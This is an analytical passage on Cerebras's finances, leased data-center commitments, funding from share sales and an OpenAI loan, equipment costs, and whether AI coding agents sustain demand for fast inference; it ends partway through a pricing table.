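Cerebras's gross profit has so far not covered its spending on research, marketing and administration. In 2025 the company made a gross profit of $199.1 million and spent $344.9 million on these, including $243.3 million on research and development. Its operating loss grew from $101.4 million in 2024 to $145.9 million in 2025. Marketing and sales expenses more than tripled, to $70.6 million.

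Cerebras nevertheless reported net income of $237.8 million for 2025, because of a $363.3 million gain on the end of a forward contract that it had been carrying as a liability. Without that gain, which was not revenue and had nothing to do with chips or hosting, it would have had a net loss of $125.5 million. The same contract had distorted the 2024 result in the opposite direction, when an increase in the liability added $401.3 million to the net loss of $481.6 million. The operating losses reflect much better how the business did in both years.

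Some press reports gave the 2025 profit as $87.9 million, and the data site Simply Wall St lists it as $88 million. This is almost certainly the part of the $237.8 million net income that belonged to common shareholders. Before the listing, investors in Cerebras's private funding rounds held preferred shares with a claim on part of any profit, so the company had to divide its net income between the two groups to calculate earnings per share. Cerebras did the same in its accounts for the first half of 2025, assigning $110.6 million of $285.6 million to common shareholders.

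Simply Wall St also notes the one-off gain, but the gain must be subtracted from the full $237.8 million. Subtracting it from $88 million would give a loss of about $275 million, more than twice the real one.

The operating loss grew from $15.0 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $477.2 million in the second, of which stock pay made up $377.0 million. The core operating loss, which leaves out stock pay, warrants and reimbursements, grew from $3.5 million to $33.6 million. In the third quarter, Wheatley reports, the core operating margin was −14%, much better than the −24% Cerebras had forecast. This margin equals a loss of about $32 million. Stock pay was still $155.1 million that quarter, so it remains a large expense even after the catch-up at the listing.

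证券时报 reported that Cerebras also moved into profit in the third quarter, with core net income of $29.8 million. Its core operations lost about $32 million, so it must have earned roughly $62 million from other sources. Most of that was probably interest on its cash and investments, which stood at $8.6 billion at the end of June, after the share offering.

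## Leased data centers: long commitments and late buildings

Cerebras runs its cloud in data centers that belong to other companies. It says in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026) that it leases or licenses the space and doesn't control how the facilities operate. Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) calls Cerebras a "data center operator", which is easy to misread as meaning that it runs the buildings. Cerebras may build its own data centers one day, but warns that it would first have to hire people who know how to run large construction projects.

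Summaries of Cerebras's earnings calls mention its "own" data centers, which presumably means leased space filled with its own machines, as opposed to the installed machines it has been renting back from a customer. The landlord provides the building and its power connection, while Cerebras provides and runs the machines. Cerebras avoids most of the construction cost, but it owes rent for years and can't open a data center until the landlord finishes the building.

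### The sites and what they need

In March 2025 Cerebras announced six data centers, including one in France. In May 2026 all of its data centers were in the United States and Canada, so the French site was evidently not yet in use.

The Oklahoma City data center opened in September 2025 with more than 300 CS-3s. A CS-3 draws up to about 23 kilowatts, so 300 of them need up to about 7 megawatts, not counting the cooling plant. OpenAI has ordered 750 megawatts, roughly a hundred times as much.

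Cerebras usually gives investors one capacity figure for all its sites, combining working data centers with buildings that landlords haven't finished. In August it had more than 600 megawatts "live and under contract for delivery by the end of 2027", and by November it had 700. Judging by its cloud revenue, Cerebras probably had fewer than 100 megawatts running in the third quarter, which would leave at least 600 of the 700 still to be delivered.

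Few existing buildings can house these machines without changes. A CS-3 fills about a third of a standard rack, and two in one rack can draw more than 45 kilowatts. Many older data centers were designed for 10 kilowatts or less per rack. It is hard to remove that much heat from a rack with fans. Cerebras therefore looks for buildings with liquid cooling, extra power and fast network connections. Landlords often have to refit buildings extensively, which Cerebras describes as slower, more expensive and less efficient than leasing space designed for its machines. It also warns that a refitted building may still not meet all its requirements. OpenAI's conditions on site size and security limit the choice further.

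### Long leases and shorter customer contracts

Cerebras's data center contracts are long-term, and it has limited rights to end them early. Many also include large liquidated damages, which are preset sums a tenant owes if it breaks the agreement. Most of its inference customers pay by use or reserve capacity for a shorter term. If they leave, Cerebras has to resell the capacity quickly or pay for space it isn't using.

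Consider a hypothetical 10-megawatt site with a ten-year lease and one customer on a four-year take-or-pay contract. The assumptions are:

- Rent is $15 million a year, and Cerebras can't end the lease early.
- The machines cost $60 million.
- Power and staff cost $10 million a year while the machines run.
- The customer pays $70 million a year, close to the low end of the rough price calculated earlier for OpenAI.

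Over four years, the customer pays $280 million and the site costs $160 million, leaving a profit of $120 million. The 43% gross margin is about what Cerebras's whole cloud business earned on the core measure in the second quarter of 2026. The customer then leaves, and Cerebras still owes $90 million in rent over the next six years. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars and ignores interest and inflation.

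| What happens in years 5 to 10 | Result for those years | Profit over ten years |
|---|---:|---:|
| The building stands empty | −90 | 30 |
| Cerebras sublets the space at two-thirds of its own rent | −30 | 90 |
| After one empty year, new customers rent the old machines at half the original price | +35 | 155 |

In the first case, losing the customer eliminates most of the profit, but the project still makes money overall because rent was only about a fifth of what the customer paid. The third case is optimistic because the machines would be ten years old by the end and competing with much faster ones.

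A shorter contract makes the result far worse. If the customer left after one year and nobody replaced it, Cerebras would have collected $70 million and would lose $150 million over the life of the lease. The machines would still be nearly new, so Cerebras could probably find other uses for them. But a customer that pays by the token can leave at any time, and Cerebras says many of its customers and prospects are startups that may not survive.

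Cerebras also can't count on filling empty machines at a good price. It owes the rent whether or not the machines run, so it would be better off accepting any price above the $10 million a year it costs to run them than leaving them off. That is one-seventh of the original price. Other hosts with long leases would be in the same position, so if demand for inference fell across the industry, prices could fall a long way and subletting would be difficult too.

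The mismatch can also work in Cerebras's favor. When data center space is scarce, a long lease signed when rents were lower is valuable, and the tenant may be able to sublet the space for more than it pays. Cerebras would lose most if it signed its leases during a shortage and its customers left during a glut.

### How far OpenAI's contract helps

OpenAI's contract removes most of this risk while a tranche of capacity is in service. In the example, OpenAI would cover the $15 million of rent and much of the $10 million of running costs on top of its take-or-pay fee. OpenAI also repays the cost of fitting out the building, which is especially useful because a tenant can't take pipes and power equipment when it leaves.

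The protection ends with the tranche's term, after three to five years. Cerebras warns that OpenAI may not renew and that Cerebras may not find other customers to fill the capacity. The terms will also end close together, because Cerebras is due to deliver all the tranches between 2026 and 2028. At the example's rent of $1.5 million per megawatt, 750 megawatts would cost about $1.1 billion a year, more than the core revenue Cerebras expects for 2026.

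The longer the leases run, the more of this rent Cerebras would still owe after OpenAI left. If a four-year lease were used to serve a four-year tranche, Cerebras would owe nothing afterward, but a developer that has borrowed to build a large data center usually wants a tenant for longer than that.

### What Cerebras owes its landlords

At the end of 2025, Cerebras owed $318.9 million in fixed lease payments. Its balance sheet showed a lease liability of $261.8 million because accountants discount future payments. At Cerebras's average discount rate of 8.6%, the difference implies that the average payment was about 2.4 years away, which is consistent with leases that have equal payments and about five years left.

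The leases behind Cerebras's existing cloud were therefore probably shorter than the one in the example, and the mismatch with a three- or four-year customer contract was modest. Newer leases may well be longer. Cerebras says that the size of its data centers and the value of the contracts have grown substantially in a short time, and that the terms it used for earlier deals may not suit such large commitments.

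By June 30, 2026, the lease liability had more than doubled to $568.8 million. Of that, $88.4 million was due within a year.

Even this figure leaves out most of the planned expansion. Under US accounting rules, a tenant adds a lease to its balance sheet when the landlord makes the space available, not when the two sign the lease. If a company signs a lease in 2026 for a building that becomes available in 2027, it discloses the commitment in the notes to its accounts but shows no liability until 2027.

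The example's rent of $1.5 million per megawatt-year gives a rough idea of how much the liability leaves out. At that rent, $568.8 million would correspond to about 95 megawatts on five-year leases, or about 60 on ten-year leases. Cerebras had more than 600 megawatts live or under contract when it reported that liability in August. The other 500 or so would cost about $750 million a year, or $3.8 billion over five years and $7.5 billion over ten. The true amount could differ a lot, since rents vary by place and some of Cerebras's agreements are licenses that may not count as leases. But Cerebras's commitments to landlords are almost certainly several times the liability on its balance sheet.

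### Disputes and deadlines

Demand for data center space is so high that Cerebras often has to rely on developers with little record of finishing such projects. Cerebras says in the May amendment that many "lack demonstrable experience across required phases of data center projects", which makes it hard to judge whether they will finish on time. It says it also has limited experience in assessing developers.

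Cerebras says that some data center providers it signed with proved unsatisfactory and that it has had costly disputes with providers. It doesn't name them or give amounts. Disputes, outages and late openings have led to legal costs, settlements, damages or penalties owed to customers, and Cerebras has given some customers credits or refunds after service interruptions.

If a landlord delivers a building late, Cerebras may still have to meet its own deadlines with OpenAI or other customers, and the penalty the landlord owes may not cover the loss. The penalty might be based on the rent, for instance, while Cerebras loses the customer's fee. In the example above, the rent is $1.25 million a month and the customer's fee is $5.8 million a month.

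Local governments can also cause delays. Cerebras says in its filing that some have restricted data centers or temporarily banned new ones because of concerns about energy use, the environment and the cost of power. *'Shouldn't be allowed to talk in public'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Feldman has since blamed talk of AI doom for turning small towns against data centers. The filing's explanation is more convincing as a general account, because a town has to live with the power lines and electricity bills whatever its residents think of AI.

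### The shortage of 2026

The shortage of buildings became obvious in June, when Cerebras released its first earnings report as a public company. Revenue had nearly doubled, but Dina reports that the shares fell about 10% because the shortage was reducing margins.

Cerebras seemed to be catching up in August. It announced the 600-megawatt total and said it was looking at gigawatts of further sites.

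In November Cerebras disclosed that it was behind on its largest contract. The first block of capacity was late, according to 金融界's *Cerebras(CBRS.US)业绩及指引双双超预期* (2026), which summarizes a Morgan Stanley research note. Cerebras had enough chips and machines but not enough finished buildings, so it expected cloud revenue to stay roughly flat in the fourth quarter.

Accounts of what caused the delay differ slightly. Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026) reports that Feldman blamed industry-wide shortages of land and power. A bulletin from 新浪财经 (2026) says he attributed the delay to late contracts for data center capacity. Both can be true, but the second puts more of the responsibility on Cerebras. The company agreed to OpenAI's delivery dates in December 2025 and was still adding contracts for space between August and November 2026,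 so it had probably promised much of the capacity before it knew where the machines would go.

Cerebras would have found it hard to lease the data centers before signing OpenAI as a customer. Landlords often want prepayments or financial guarantees, and Cerebras had far less money before its share offering. Landlords would also have been more willing to lease to Cerebras once it had OpenAI's business. But Cerebras took on fixed deadlines while the supply of buildings was outside its control.

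### What the delay costs

The penalties look manageable so far. According to 金融界, Cerebras expects to owe credits for the late capacity and will spread them over the rest of the contract. It calls them small compared with its backlog, and has already subtracted them from the $26.1 billion it reported for the end of September. Morgan Stanley estimates the credits at $600 million to $900 million, or about 3% of the backlog.

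If a shortfall lasts at least 90 days, either side may cancel the affected capacity. Neither had done so by November. Cerebras expects that less than 5% of the committed capacity, or under 38 megawatts, could be exposed to cancellation in 2026. Most of the new capacity won't arrive until mid-2027 or later, so the exposure could grow after 2026 before it shrinks.

Morgan Stanley had expected the first block to be fully running in early 2027. Cerebras now says it will be back on its contractual schedule in the second half of that year. To use all 700 megawatts by the end of 2027, it would have to add around 600, mostly in six months. That is about 300 megawatts a quarter, three times the total it was probably running in the third quarter of 2026. After a landlord hands over a building, Cerebras also has to install and test the machines.

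Morgan Stanley expects about 500 megawatts of data center capacity to go into operation in the second half of 2027. It still recommends buying the shares but has become more cautious about Cerebras's long-term growth. Its caution deserves some weight because it was one of the banks that sold the shares to investors in May.

Meanwhile, Cerebras is speeding up production. In August it said that its manufacturing capacity would grow more than tenfold in 2026 and that it had secured the wafers it needed. Its design also avoids the separate high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that are in short supply for other AI chips. Cerebras can sell machines that it has no data center space for, and higher hardware sales account for all of the revenue increase it expects in the fourth quarter.

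So the shortage is temporarily pushing Cerebras back toward selling systems. Hardware buyers need finished buildings too, but Cerebras usually records the revenue when it delivers the machines, not when they begin operating. Oracle is among the customers due to receive machines starting in the fourth quarter of 2026, and it expects to open its service in the summer of 2027.

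## How much capital the cloud needs and who supplies it

Customers who buy machines often pay Cerebras before it builds them, but those who rent hosted computing pay over several years for machines that Cerebras has already paid for and installed. The cloud therefore needs much more money upfront than the hardware business, even if both eventually earn the same margin.

### Paid before and paid after

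In 2024, when Cerebras still sold mostly hardware, its customer deposits rose by $640.3 million, more than twice its revenue for the year. Its operations brought in $452.0 million of cash, but would have used about $188 million without the increase in deposits.

Cerebras eventually has to earn these deposits. When it ships a machine that the customer has already paid for, it records revenue but gets no new cash. Deposits fell by $320.6 million in the first half of 2025, and by June 2026 only $242.7 million remained. In its prospectus, Cerebras also says it must hold some customers' advances in trust, use them only for the purposes named in the order, and in some circumstances refund the unspent part on demand.

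In its cloud business, Cerebras pays for equipment before customers pay to use it, which reverses the order of payment when it sold systems. Its spending on property and equipment rose from $23.4 million in 2024 to $382.7 million in 2025, mainly for cloud systems. The table gives cash flows in millions of dollars. The annual figures match WallStSmart's *Cerebras Systems Inc. Class A Common Stock (CBRS) Financial statements* (2026), and the half-year figures come from the company's second-quarter results.

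| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cash from operations | 452.0 | −10.1 | −47.5 |
| Spending on property and equipment | 23.4 | 382.7 | 548.9 |
| Cash left over | 428.5 | −392.8 | −596.4 |

In the second quarter of 2026 alone, Cerebras spent $416.9 million on property and equipment, more than in all of 2025.

Cerebras can also put a machine it built for sale into its own cloud. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the report for the first quarter of 2026, records a $40.5 million transfer from inventory to property and equipment in the same quarter of 2025. The spending line in the table leaves out such transfers, so it slightly understates what went into the cloud in 2025.

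A cloud can run short of cash even when every site makes money. If the machines for one megawatt cost $12 million and brought in $6 million a year after running costs, they would pay for themselves in two years. But a cloud that runs 50 megawatts and wants to add 100 more in a year would take in $300 million after running costs and spend $1.2 billion on machines. It would have to get the other $900 million from investors, lenders or customers.

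### Where the money came from

Cerebras raised most of its money in the nine months around the OpenAI contract.

| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| September 2025 | Private investors (Series G) | $1.1 billion |
| January 2026 | Private investors (Series H) | $1.0 billion |
| January 2026 | Loan from OpenAI | $1.0 billion |
| April 2026 | Bank credit line, $250 million at first | up to $850 million |
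| May 2026 | Public share offering, after costs | $6.2 billion |

The two private rounds were about the same size, but the second diluted existing shareholders much less. Series G valued the company at $8.1 billion, so the new investors got about 14% of it. Series H valued it at $23 billion, according to Sacra, and the investors got a little over 4%. Cerebras signed OpenAI between the two rounds, which probably explains much of the difference.

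In March, when Cerebras leased a data center in Canada, the landlord also made a small investment, buying $15.0 million of Cerebras shares at the Series H price.

Cerebras arranged the credit line on April 14 with a group of lenders, with Morgan Stanley as agent. At first it could use only $250 million of the line, and only for standby letters of credit to data center landlords and developers. In such a letter, a bank promises to pay the landlord if the tenant doesn't. Cerebras had to back these promises with cash, so the line helped it sign leases but provided no money for machines.

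On June 17, after the share offering, Cerebras's borrowing limit rose to $850 million, and the company became free to borrow for general purposes. The lenders now have a claim on most of its assets. Interest is 2.25 percentage points above a standard market rate, and Cerebras must keep at least $150 million in unrestricted cash and unused credit.

In a press release about its $850 million credit line, Cerebras (2026) said it had raised $2.85 billion in eight months. That total includes the full credit line, although most of the credit depended on a share offering that hadn't happened yet.

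The offering was far larger than expected. According to Bloomberg, people familiar with the plans thought in March that it could raise about $2 billion. By May 11 Cerebras was offering 30 million shares at $150 to $160 each. It sold them at $185, for $5.55 billion, of which the banks kept $130 million. The banks then used their option to buy another 4.5 million shares, bringing the total to $6.4 billion before costs and $6.2 billion after. Cerebras used $416 million of this almost immediately to pay tax on shares that its employees received when it went public.

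Cerebras's offering brought in twelve times its 2025 revenue. The company said in August that it had raised the money from the offering and the credit line "to accelerate the pace of our data center acquisitions". Its prospectus lists broader reasons for wanting capital, including new products, better operating infrastructure, expansion abroad and buying other businesses. Cerebras also warns in it that "we expect to require significant additional capital".

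In June Cerebras told investors it had enough money for at least the next 12 months. It said its needs after that would depend partly on how much of its business comes from the cloud.

### What 750 megawatts may cost to equip

OpenAI's contract requires the largest share of this money. Estimating the cost by counting machines gives an absurd answer.

A CS-3 draws up to about 23 kilowatts. If cooling, networking and supporting servers add 30%, each machine needs about 30 kilowatts, so 750 megawatts could power 25,000 of them. A CS-3 reportedly sells for up to $3 million. At the 2025 hardware margin, a machine sold at that price would cost $1.7 million to make, and 25,000 would cost about $43 billion. OpenAI is paying more than $20 billion, which is surely not enough to justify spending that much on machines.

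Cerebras's balance sheet suggests that a CS-3 costs the company much less than $3 million. At the end of 2025, all of its data center and computer equipment had cost it $277.4 million. The Oklahoma City site alone had more than 300 CS-3s. If Cerebras owns them, they cost at most about $0.9 million each, and probably much less, since the total also covers other sites and equipment. Large buyers presumably pay well under $3 million per system too.

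A better estimate starts with what OpenAI will pay and assumes that Cerebras priced the contract to make a profit:

equipment cost = fees × (1 − gross margin) × machines' share of costs ÷ share of the machines' value used up during the contract

The estimates below assume that:

- OpenAI pays $20 billion in fees, the founders' minimum, over four years for each tranche.
- It reimburses rent, power and fitting out separately, so the fees have to cover only the machines, staff and other running costs.
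- The machines resemble today's in cost per megawatt, or their successors do.

| Case | Gross margin | Machines' share of costs | Value used up | Equipment cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 60% | 75% | 100% | $6 billion |
| Middle | 40% | 75% | 100% | $9 billion |
| High | 40% | 100% | 75% | $16 billion |

The low case uses Cerebras's long-term margin target, and the other two use roughly the core margin its cloud earned in the second quarter of 2026. In the high case, Cerebras can afford to spend more because the machines are still worth a quarter of their cost when OpenAI's term ends.

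Divided among 25,000 machines, these totals come to $240,000, $360,000 and $640,000 per machine. Cerebras would have to make machines very cheaply to reach the low case. It might manage that as it expands production more than tenfold, but the upper half of the range seems more likely.

The cloud's early results give a rough check. In the first quarter of 2026, Cerebras owned data center and computer equipment that had cost about $285 million, and hosting probably brought in $35 million to $50 million, an annual rate of $140 million to $200 million. At that ratio, bringing in $5 billion a year from OpenAI would require $7 billion to $10 billion of equipment. This estimate is too high to the extent that some of the equipment was for research, and too low if OpenAI pays less than other customers for the same computing.

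All of these figures could be far off. If Cerebras underpriced the contract to win OpenAI, the machines could cost more than the high case, and the formula would not account for the difference.

### Whether the money in hand is enough

Cerebras had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments on June 30, 2026, of which $685 million was restricted. It had not drawn on its $850 million credit line.

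Cerebras can use fees from the first tranches to help pay for later ones, so it doesn't need the whole equipment cost at once. The most it needs at any one time depends on the schedule. Suppose it has 100 megawatts in service at the end of 2026, 500 at the end of 2027 and 750 at the end of 2028, and that it averages 40, 200 and 625 megawatts during those years. Suppose also that the first $1.0 billion of OpenAI's fees brings in no cash because it repays OpenAI's loan to Cerebras.

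| Case | Equipment cost | Most cash tied up | When |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Low | $6 billion | $3.6 billion | End of 2027 |
| Middle | $9 billion | $5.6 billion | End of 2027 |
| High | $16 billion | $11.2 billion | End of 2028 |

The actual peaks would be somewhat higher, since Cerebras has to buy machines some months before they bring in revenue. In the first two cases, it could equip OpenAI's committed capacity with the cash it had in June. In the high case, it would be about $2.6 billion short, and the credit line would cover only a third of that.

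Cerebras also needs money to build machines for its other cloud customers and to pay rent. In the first half of 2026 it signed leases for buildings that weren't yet available. Future rent on them totals about $3.9 billion, and OpenAI is likely to reimburse only some of it. Operating losses require less money. In August Cerebras forecast a core operating margin of −19% to −17% for the year, a loss of about $160 million on the revenue it then expected.

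Hardware sales relieve some of the pressure to raise capital, because Cerebras recovers the cost of a machine much sooner by selling it than by hosting it. In June, Cerebras forecast core revenue of $855 million to $865 million for 2026, and by November it had raised the forecast to between $940 million and $960 million, as 24/7 Wall St. reported. Hardware should supply the growth in the fourth quarter.

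The cash looks adequate for the 750 megawatts, but not for the further 1.25 gigawatts that OpenAI may choose to buy. At the same costs per megawatt, equipping that extra capacity would take another $10 billion to $27 billion. Fees from the first 750 megawatts would pay for part of it, but Cerebras would probably also need to sell new shares or borrow.

New shares have become more expensive to issue. The German financial site finanzen.net noted in *Cerebras-Aktie* (2026) that the stock was still below its offer price in December, even after the Nvidia partnership lifted it. Raising $10 billion at the December 1 morning price of $126.11 would take 79 million new shares, about 35% of the number outstanding in June, compared with 54 million at the $185 offer price.

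Debt may be easier to raise. The credit agreement excludes some assets from the lenders' claim, including those used for securitization, which means borrowing against the future income from particular contracts or equipment. Cerebras could therefore offer a new lender one site's machines, and the fees OpenAI has promised to pay for them, as collateral. The cost of such a loan would depend mostly on how creditworthy lenders consider OpenAI.

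### If the machines age too quickly

The cloud's reported margin depends partly on how long Cerebras expects its machines to last, because depreciation spreads their cost over that period. A longer period lowers the yearly expense and raises the margin, even though Cerebras has already paid for the machines.

Cerebras's first-quarter accounts imply that it depreciates its equipment over about four and a half years on average. It recorded $18.2 million of depreciation in the quarter, or $73 million at an annual rate, on equipment in use that had cost about $335 million.

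Overestimating how long the machines will stay useful could be expensive. In the middle case above, $9 billion of machines would add $2.0 billion a year to costs if they were useful for four and a half years, but $3.0 billion a year if they were useful for only three. The extra $1.0 billion equals 20% of OpenAI's yearly fees, enough to cut a 40% gross margin to 20%.

OpenAI's take-or-pay fees protect Cerebras from much of this risk, but only until a tranche ends. After a three-year tranche, a third of the cost of machines with a four-and-a-half-year life would still be on the balance sheet, or $3.0 billion in this example. Cerebras would have to find customers willing to pay enough for them or write down their value.

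Customers who pay by the token give Cerebras less protection, because it would have to charge less for tokens from its old machines to keep these customers from moving to newer machines.

Cerebras adds to this problem when it introduces new machines such as the CS-4. It already recorded a small charge of $2.3 million in the first quarter because of the change of generation, mainly for inventory that it no longer expected to use or sell at full value. A GPU cloud has the same problem and cannot control when Nvidia releases its next chip, whereas Cerebras can at least decide which machines to install just before a successor arrives.

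Its older chips may also hold their value better than the pace of releases suggests. The WSE-3 has only slightly more on-chip memory and bandwidth than the WSE-2. If memory and bandwidth keep improving this slowly in later generations, a CS-3 could stay useful for decode even after other systems surpass it in arithmetic. But customers are paying Cerebras for speed, and they may not pay much for a system that is no longer the fastest.

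Cerebras's depreciation will rise steeply. Of the $639.5 million it had spent on property and equipment by the end of March, $294.7 million was for assets still under construction, which a company doesn't start to depreciate until they are ready for use. If the buildings open late, machines that Cerebras has already finished will age without earning anything.

### A lender that is also the main customer

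Funding from customers arguably makes this growth safer than bank loans would. A host that borrows from banks must repay them in cash on fixed dates, even if its machines are idle. OpenAI lets Cerebras repay its loan in computing and waives the interest when it does. OpenAI also wants the machines to start running, so it has more reason than a bank to be patient with a delay.

In November 2025, some analysts feared that financial commitments would overwhelm CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company (Fortune, 2025). It had $9.7 billion in bills coming due, and its commitments looked very large compared with its revenue and cash flow. By contrast, Cerebras's only loan at the end of June 2026 was from OpenAI. Cerebras still owed $918 million on it and had more than nine times that amount in cash and investments.

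OpenAI also earned 4.5 million of its warrant shares by making the loan, so the loan was less generous than it looks from the waived interest alone. At the value Cerebras assigned them in December 2025, those shares were worth $366 million, more than a third of the loan.

Cerebras is also repaying OpenAI's loan early by crediting OpenAI's bills against it, so it receives less cash from OpenAI than it records in revenue. In the first quarter, Cerebras recorded $16.9 million of revenue from OpenAI and credited $21.6 million of bills against the loan. By the end of that quarter, OpenAI had probably paid little or no new cash for its computing. The credits had reached $86 million by the end of June, and Cerebras expected to repay another $736 million this way within a year, though late buildings may have slowed repayment. During this period, cloud revenue could grow quickly while cash from operations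 stayed weak.

Because OpenAI paid early, Cerebras has to record non-cash interest on the arrangement. This interest came to $38.6 million in the first half of 2026. Cerebras adds the same amount to deferred revenue, which it will later report as revenue from OpenAI. Some of that future revenue will therefore be money Cerebras never billed, and its definition of core revenue doesn't exclude it.

A more serious objection is that Cerebras could lose OpenAI as both its lender and its main customer, because the loan can fall due if the contract ends. A company that borrows from a bank still has the loan after losing a customer, and the bank may agree to wait for repayment. The end of the contract would also worry any new lender that had relied on OpenAI's fees.

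Most of the money for the expansion has come from selling shares rather than from OpenAI's loan, so this objection isn't decisive. Cerebras has raised about $8.9 billion since September 2025, after the tax on employees' shares, and about $7.9 billion of that came from share sales. The loan mattered most in January, when it brought in more cash than Cerebras had held at the end of 2025. Since May, shareholders have carried most of the risk, and Cerebras doesn't have to pay them back if OpenAI leaves.

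## Whether AI agents create lasting demand for fast inference

Cerebras is spending its new capital because it expects customers to keep paying for speed, mainly as AI agents spread. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses a step, uses a tool such as a search engine or a compiler, and reads the result, until it judges the task finished. A coding agent may write a function, run the tests, read the errors and try again dozens of times before a person sees anything.

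In the May 2026 amendment, Cerebras makes a long case for why this favors fast machines. It comes down to four claims:

1. Agents take many steps in sequence, so slow writing adds up to a long wait.
2. Users will pay to wait less.
3. GPUs can't match Cerebras's speed at a comparable price.
4. The demand will outlast the first contracts.

If only the first two are true, there will be a good market for speed, but other companies may supply it.

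### How much time a faster chip saves

Cerebras writes that an agent's steps depend on one another, so a delay at each step lengthens the whole task. This is right, but an agent doesn't spend all its time writing tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) estimates the length of a coding task like this:

task time = tokens written ÷ writing speed + tokens read ÷ reading speed + tool time + network delays

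Take an agent that writes 100,000 tokens and spends 300 seconds running tools, and ignore reading and network delays for now.

| Tokens per second | Writing (seconds) | Tools (seconds) | Whole task (seconds) | Times faster |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 | 1.0 |
| 250 | 400 | 300 | 700 | 1.9 |
| 800 | 125 | 300 | 425 | 3.1 |
| 1,500 | 67 | 300 | 367 | 3.5 |
| No limit | 0 | 300 | 300 | 4.3 |

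Generating tokens 15 times faster makes the whole task about 3.5 times faster, cutting the user's wait from about 22 minutes to 6. But a chip that generates 800 tokens per second already saves 94% of the time that one generating 1,500 would save, and even instant generation couldn't bring the task below 5 minutes.

The speedup depends heavily on how long the agent's tools take to run. The faster chip would finish the task nearly 11 times faster with 30 seconds of tool time, but only 1.5 times faster with half an hour, as when an agent runs a large test suite.

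Codex-Spark, the first OpenAI model to run on Cerebras machines, fits the case where agents benefit from fast inference. It is a smaller version of OpenAI's main coding model at the time and generates more than 1,000 tokens per second. By default, it makes small edits and doesn't run tests unless the user asks. This reduces the time spent running tools but leaves more of the checking to the programmer.

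While building Codex-Spark, OpenAI found that it also had to reduce delays outside the model, and it cut the overhead of each round trip between the user's computer and its servers by 80%. If the agent in the example made 50 round trips with one second of overhead each, this would save 40 seconds, which is 3% of the task's total time at 100 tokens per second and about 10% at 1,500. Such changes therefore matter more on fast chips, but OpenAI says they will speed up all its models, including those on GPUs.

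Cerebras also argues that faster inference can improve answers by letting a model do more reasoning in the same time. In one minute, a model can write 6,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second and 90,000 at 1,500 tokens per second. This argument seems stronger than the one about shorter waits, because it applies even to users who are content with today's delays. But customers have to pay for the extra tokens, and the next 84,000 will rarely improve an answer as much as the first 6,000.

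### Agents that nobody is watching

Running several slower agents in parallel is a cheaper way to finish some tasks sooner. If the example's task splits evenly into five independent parts, five agents writing 100 tokens per second each could finish it in 260 seconds, sooner than one agent writing 1,500 tokens per second. Few tasks split that evenly, and each agent has to read much of the same background. But OpenAI plans to offer this too, with Codex handing work to several models at once when the user wants "breadth and speed".

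Cerebras says in the amendment that software engineers are moving from writing code to "supervising fleets of AI coding agents". It treats this as a reason to want faster inference, but it could just as easily be a reason not to. An engineer with ten agents, each taking 1,300 seconds per task, gets a finished task every 130 seconds on average. At that rate, the engineer is probably slower than the agents. The engineer's employer then wants a lot of cheap tokens, which GPUs are good at producing when they serve many users at once.

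In its *Fast mode FAQ*, OpenAI tells customers not to run large data-processing or asynchronous jobs (those whose results nobody is waiting for) in its faster paid mode, because such jobs can raise traffic too abruptly and often don't need the speed. Unattended work is growing. When OpenAI released Codex-Spark in February, it said that its largest models could already work alone for hours, days or weeks.

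Still, a delay can matter a lot even if nobody is watching the agent. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes engineers using a fast model during outages to read logs and find the cause. It also describes researchers who used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and who now expect to run several rounds in one working day.

The number of rounds researchers can fit in again depends on the mix of work. An eight-hour run with the same proportions as the example would take about two and a quarter hours on the faster chip. If experiments took six of the eight hours, the run would still take more than six hours, and they might as well leave it overnight.

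AI agents create a need for fast inference, but in fewer cases than Cerebras suggests. The need is greatest when most of an agent's time goes to running the model, its steps must run one after another, and someone loses money or concentration while waiting.

### Evidence of demand for AI, and evidence of demand for speed

Most of the figures Cerebras gives investors are about AI in general. Its main example is coding. It cites an October 2025 survey in which developers said 42% of their code was written by AI or with its help. It also cites the reported annualized revenue of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which was $2.5 billion in February 2026.

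Claude Code's success is good evidence that people will pay for coding agents, but not that they will pay for Cerebras's kind of speed. Anthropic built that business mainly on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so if anything, it shows how much customers will spend on an agent that runs at ordinary speeds.

The market forecasts have the same weakness. Cerebras uses estimates from Bloomberg Intelligence, in billions of dollars:

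| Market | 2025 | 2029 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training infrastructure | 185 | 380 |
| Inference open to Cerebras | 66 | 292 |
| Total | 251 | 672 |

Under this forecast, training is still the larger market in 2029, and the inference figure doesn't separate fast tokens from slow ones. The amendment also includes the 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month that Google reported for its Gemini models in October 2025, but that figure doesn't separate them either. Google serves Gemini mostly on chips it designed itself.

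On the other hand, Cerebras needs only a small part of this market. At the forecast's growth rate, the inference market would reach about $139 billion in 2027. Cerebras hopes to triple its revenue that year to almost $3 billion, which would be about 2% of the market even if all of it came from inference. Feldman said in July 2026 that "everybody wants fast results", according to SiliconANGLE, but the 2027 plan can work if only a few percent of buyers will pay for them.

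Cerebras also reports that its ten largest customers of 2025 raised their combined spending by about 80% within a year of their first purchases. This is closer to evidence about its own product, but selecting the largest customers biases the result upward, because a customer that tried the machines and then cut back would be unlikely to rank among them. The group also includes G42 and MBZUAI, which bought hardware and used at least some of it for training.

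The case for fast inference also draws on history. Google found that even short delays made people search less, and faster internet connections led to new products such as real-time applications. The comparison with search works for voice assistants and for a programmer making small edits, because the person is waiting for the response. It works less well for an agent that takes 20 minutes, since by then most people have gone to do something else.

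### What people pay to wait less

The prices of AI services are more direct evidence. AI companies now sell the same model at several speeds, so a customer who picks a faster one pays extra only for speed. The table shows what OpenAI charges for a million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra. The prices come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the speed from its *Fast mode*.

| Mode | Price | Speed |
|---|---:|---|
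| Batch or Flex | $25 | For work that can wait |
| Standard | $50 | Normal |
| Fast | $100 | Up to 2.5 times normal |

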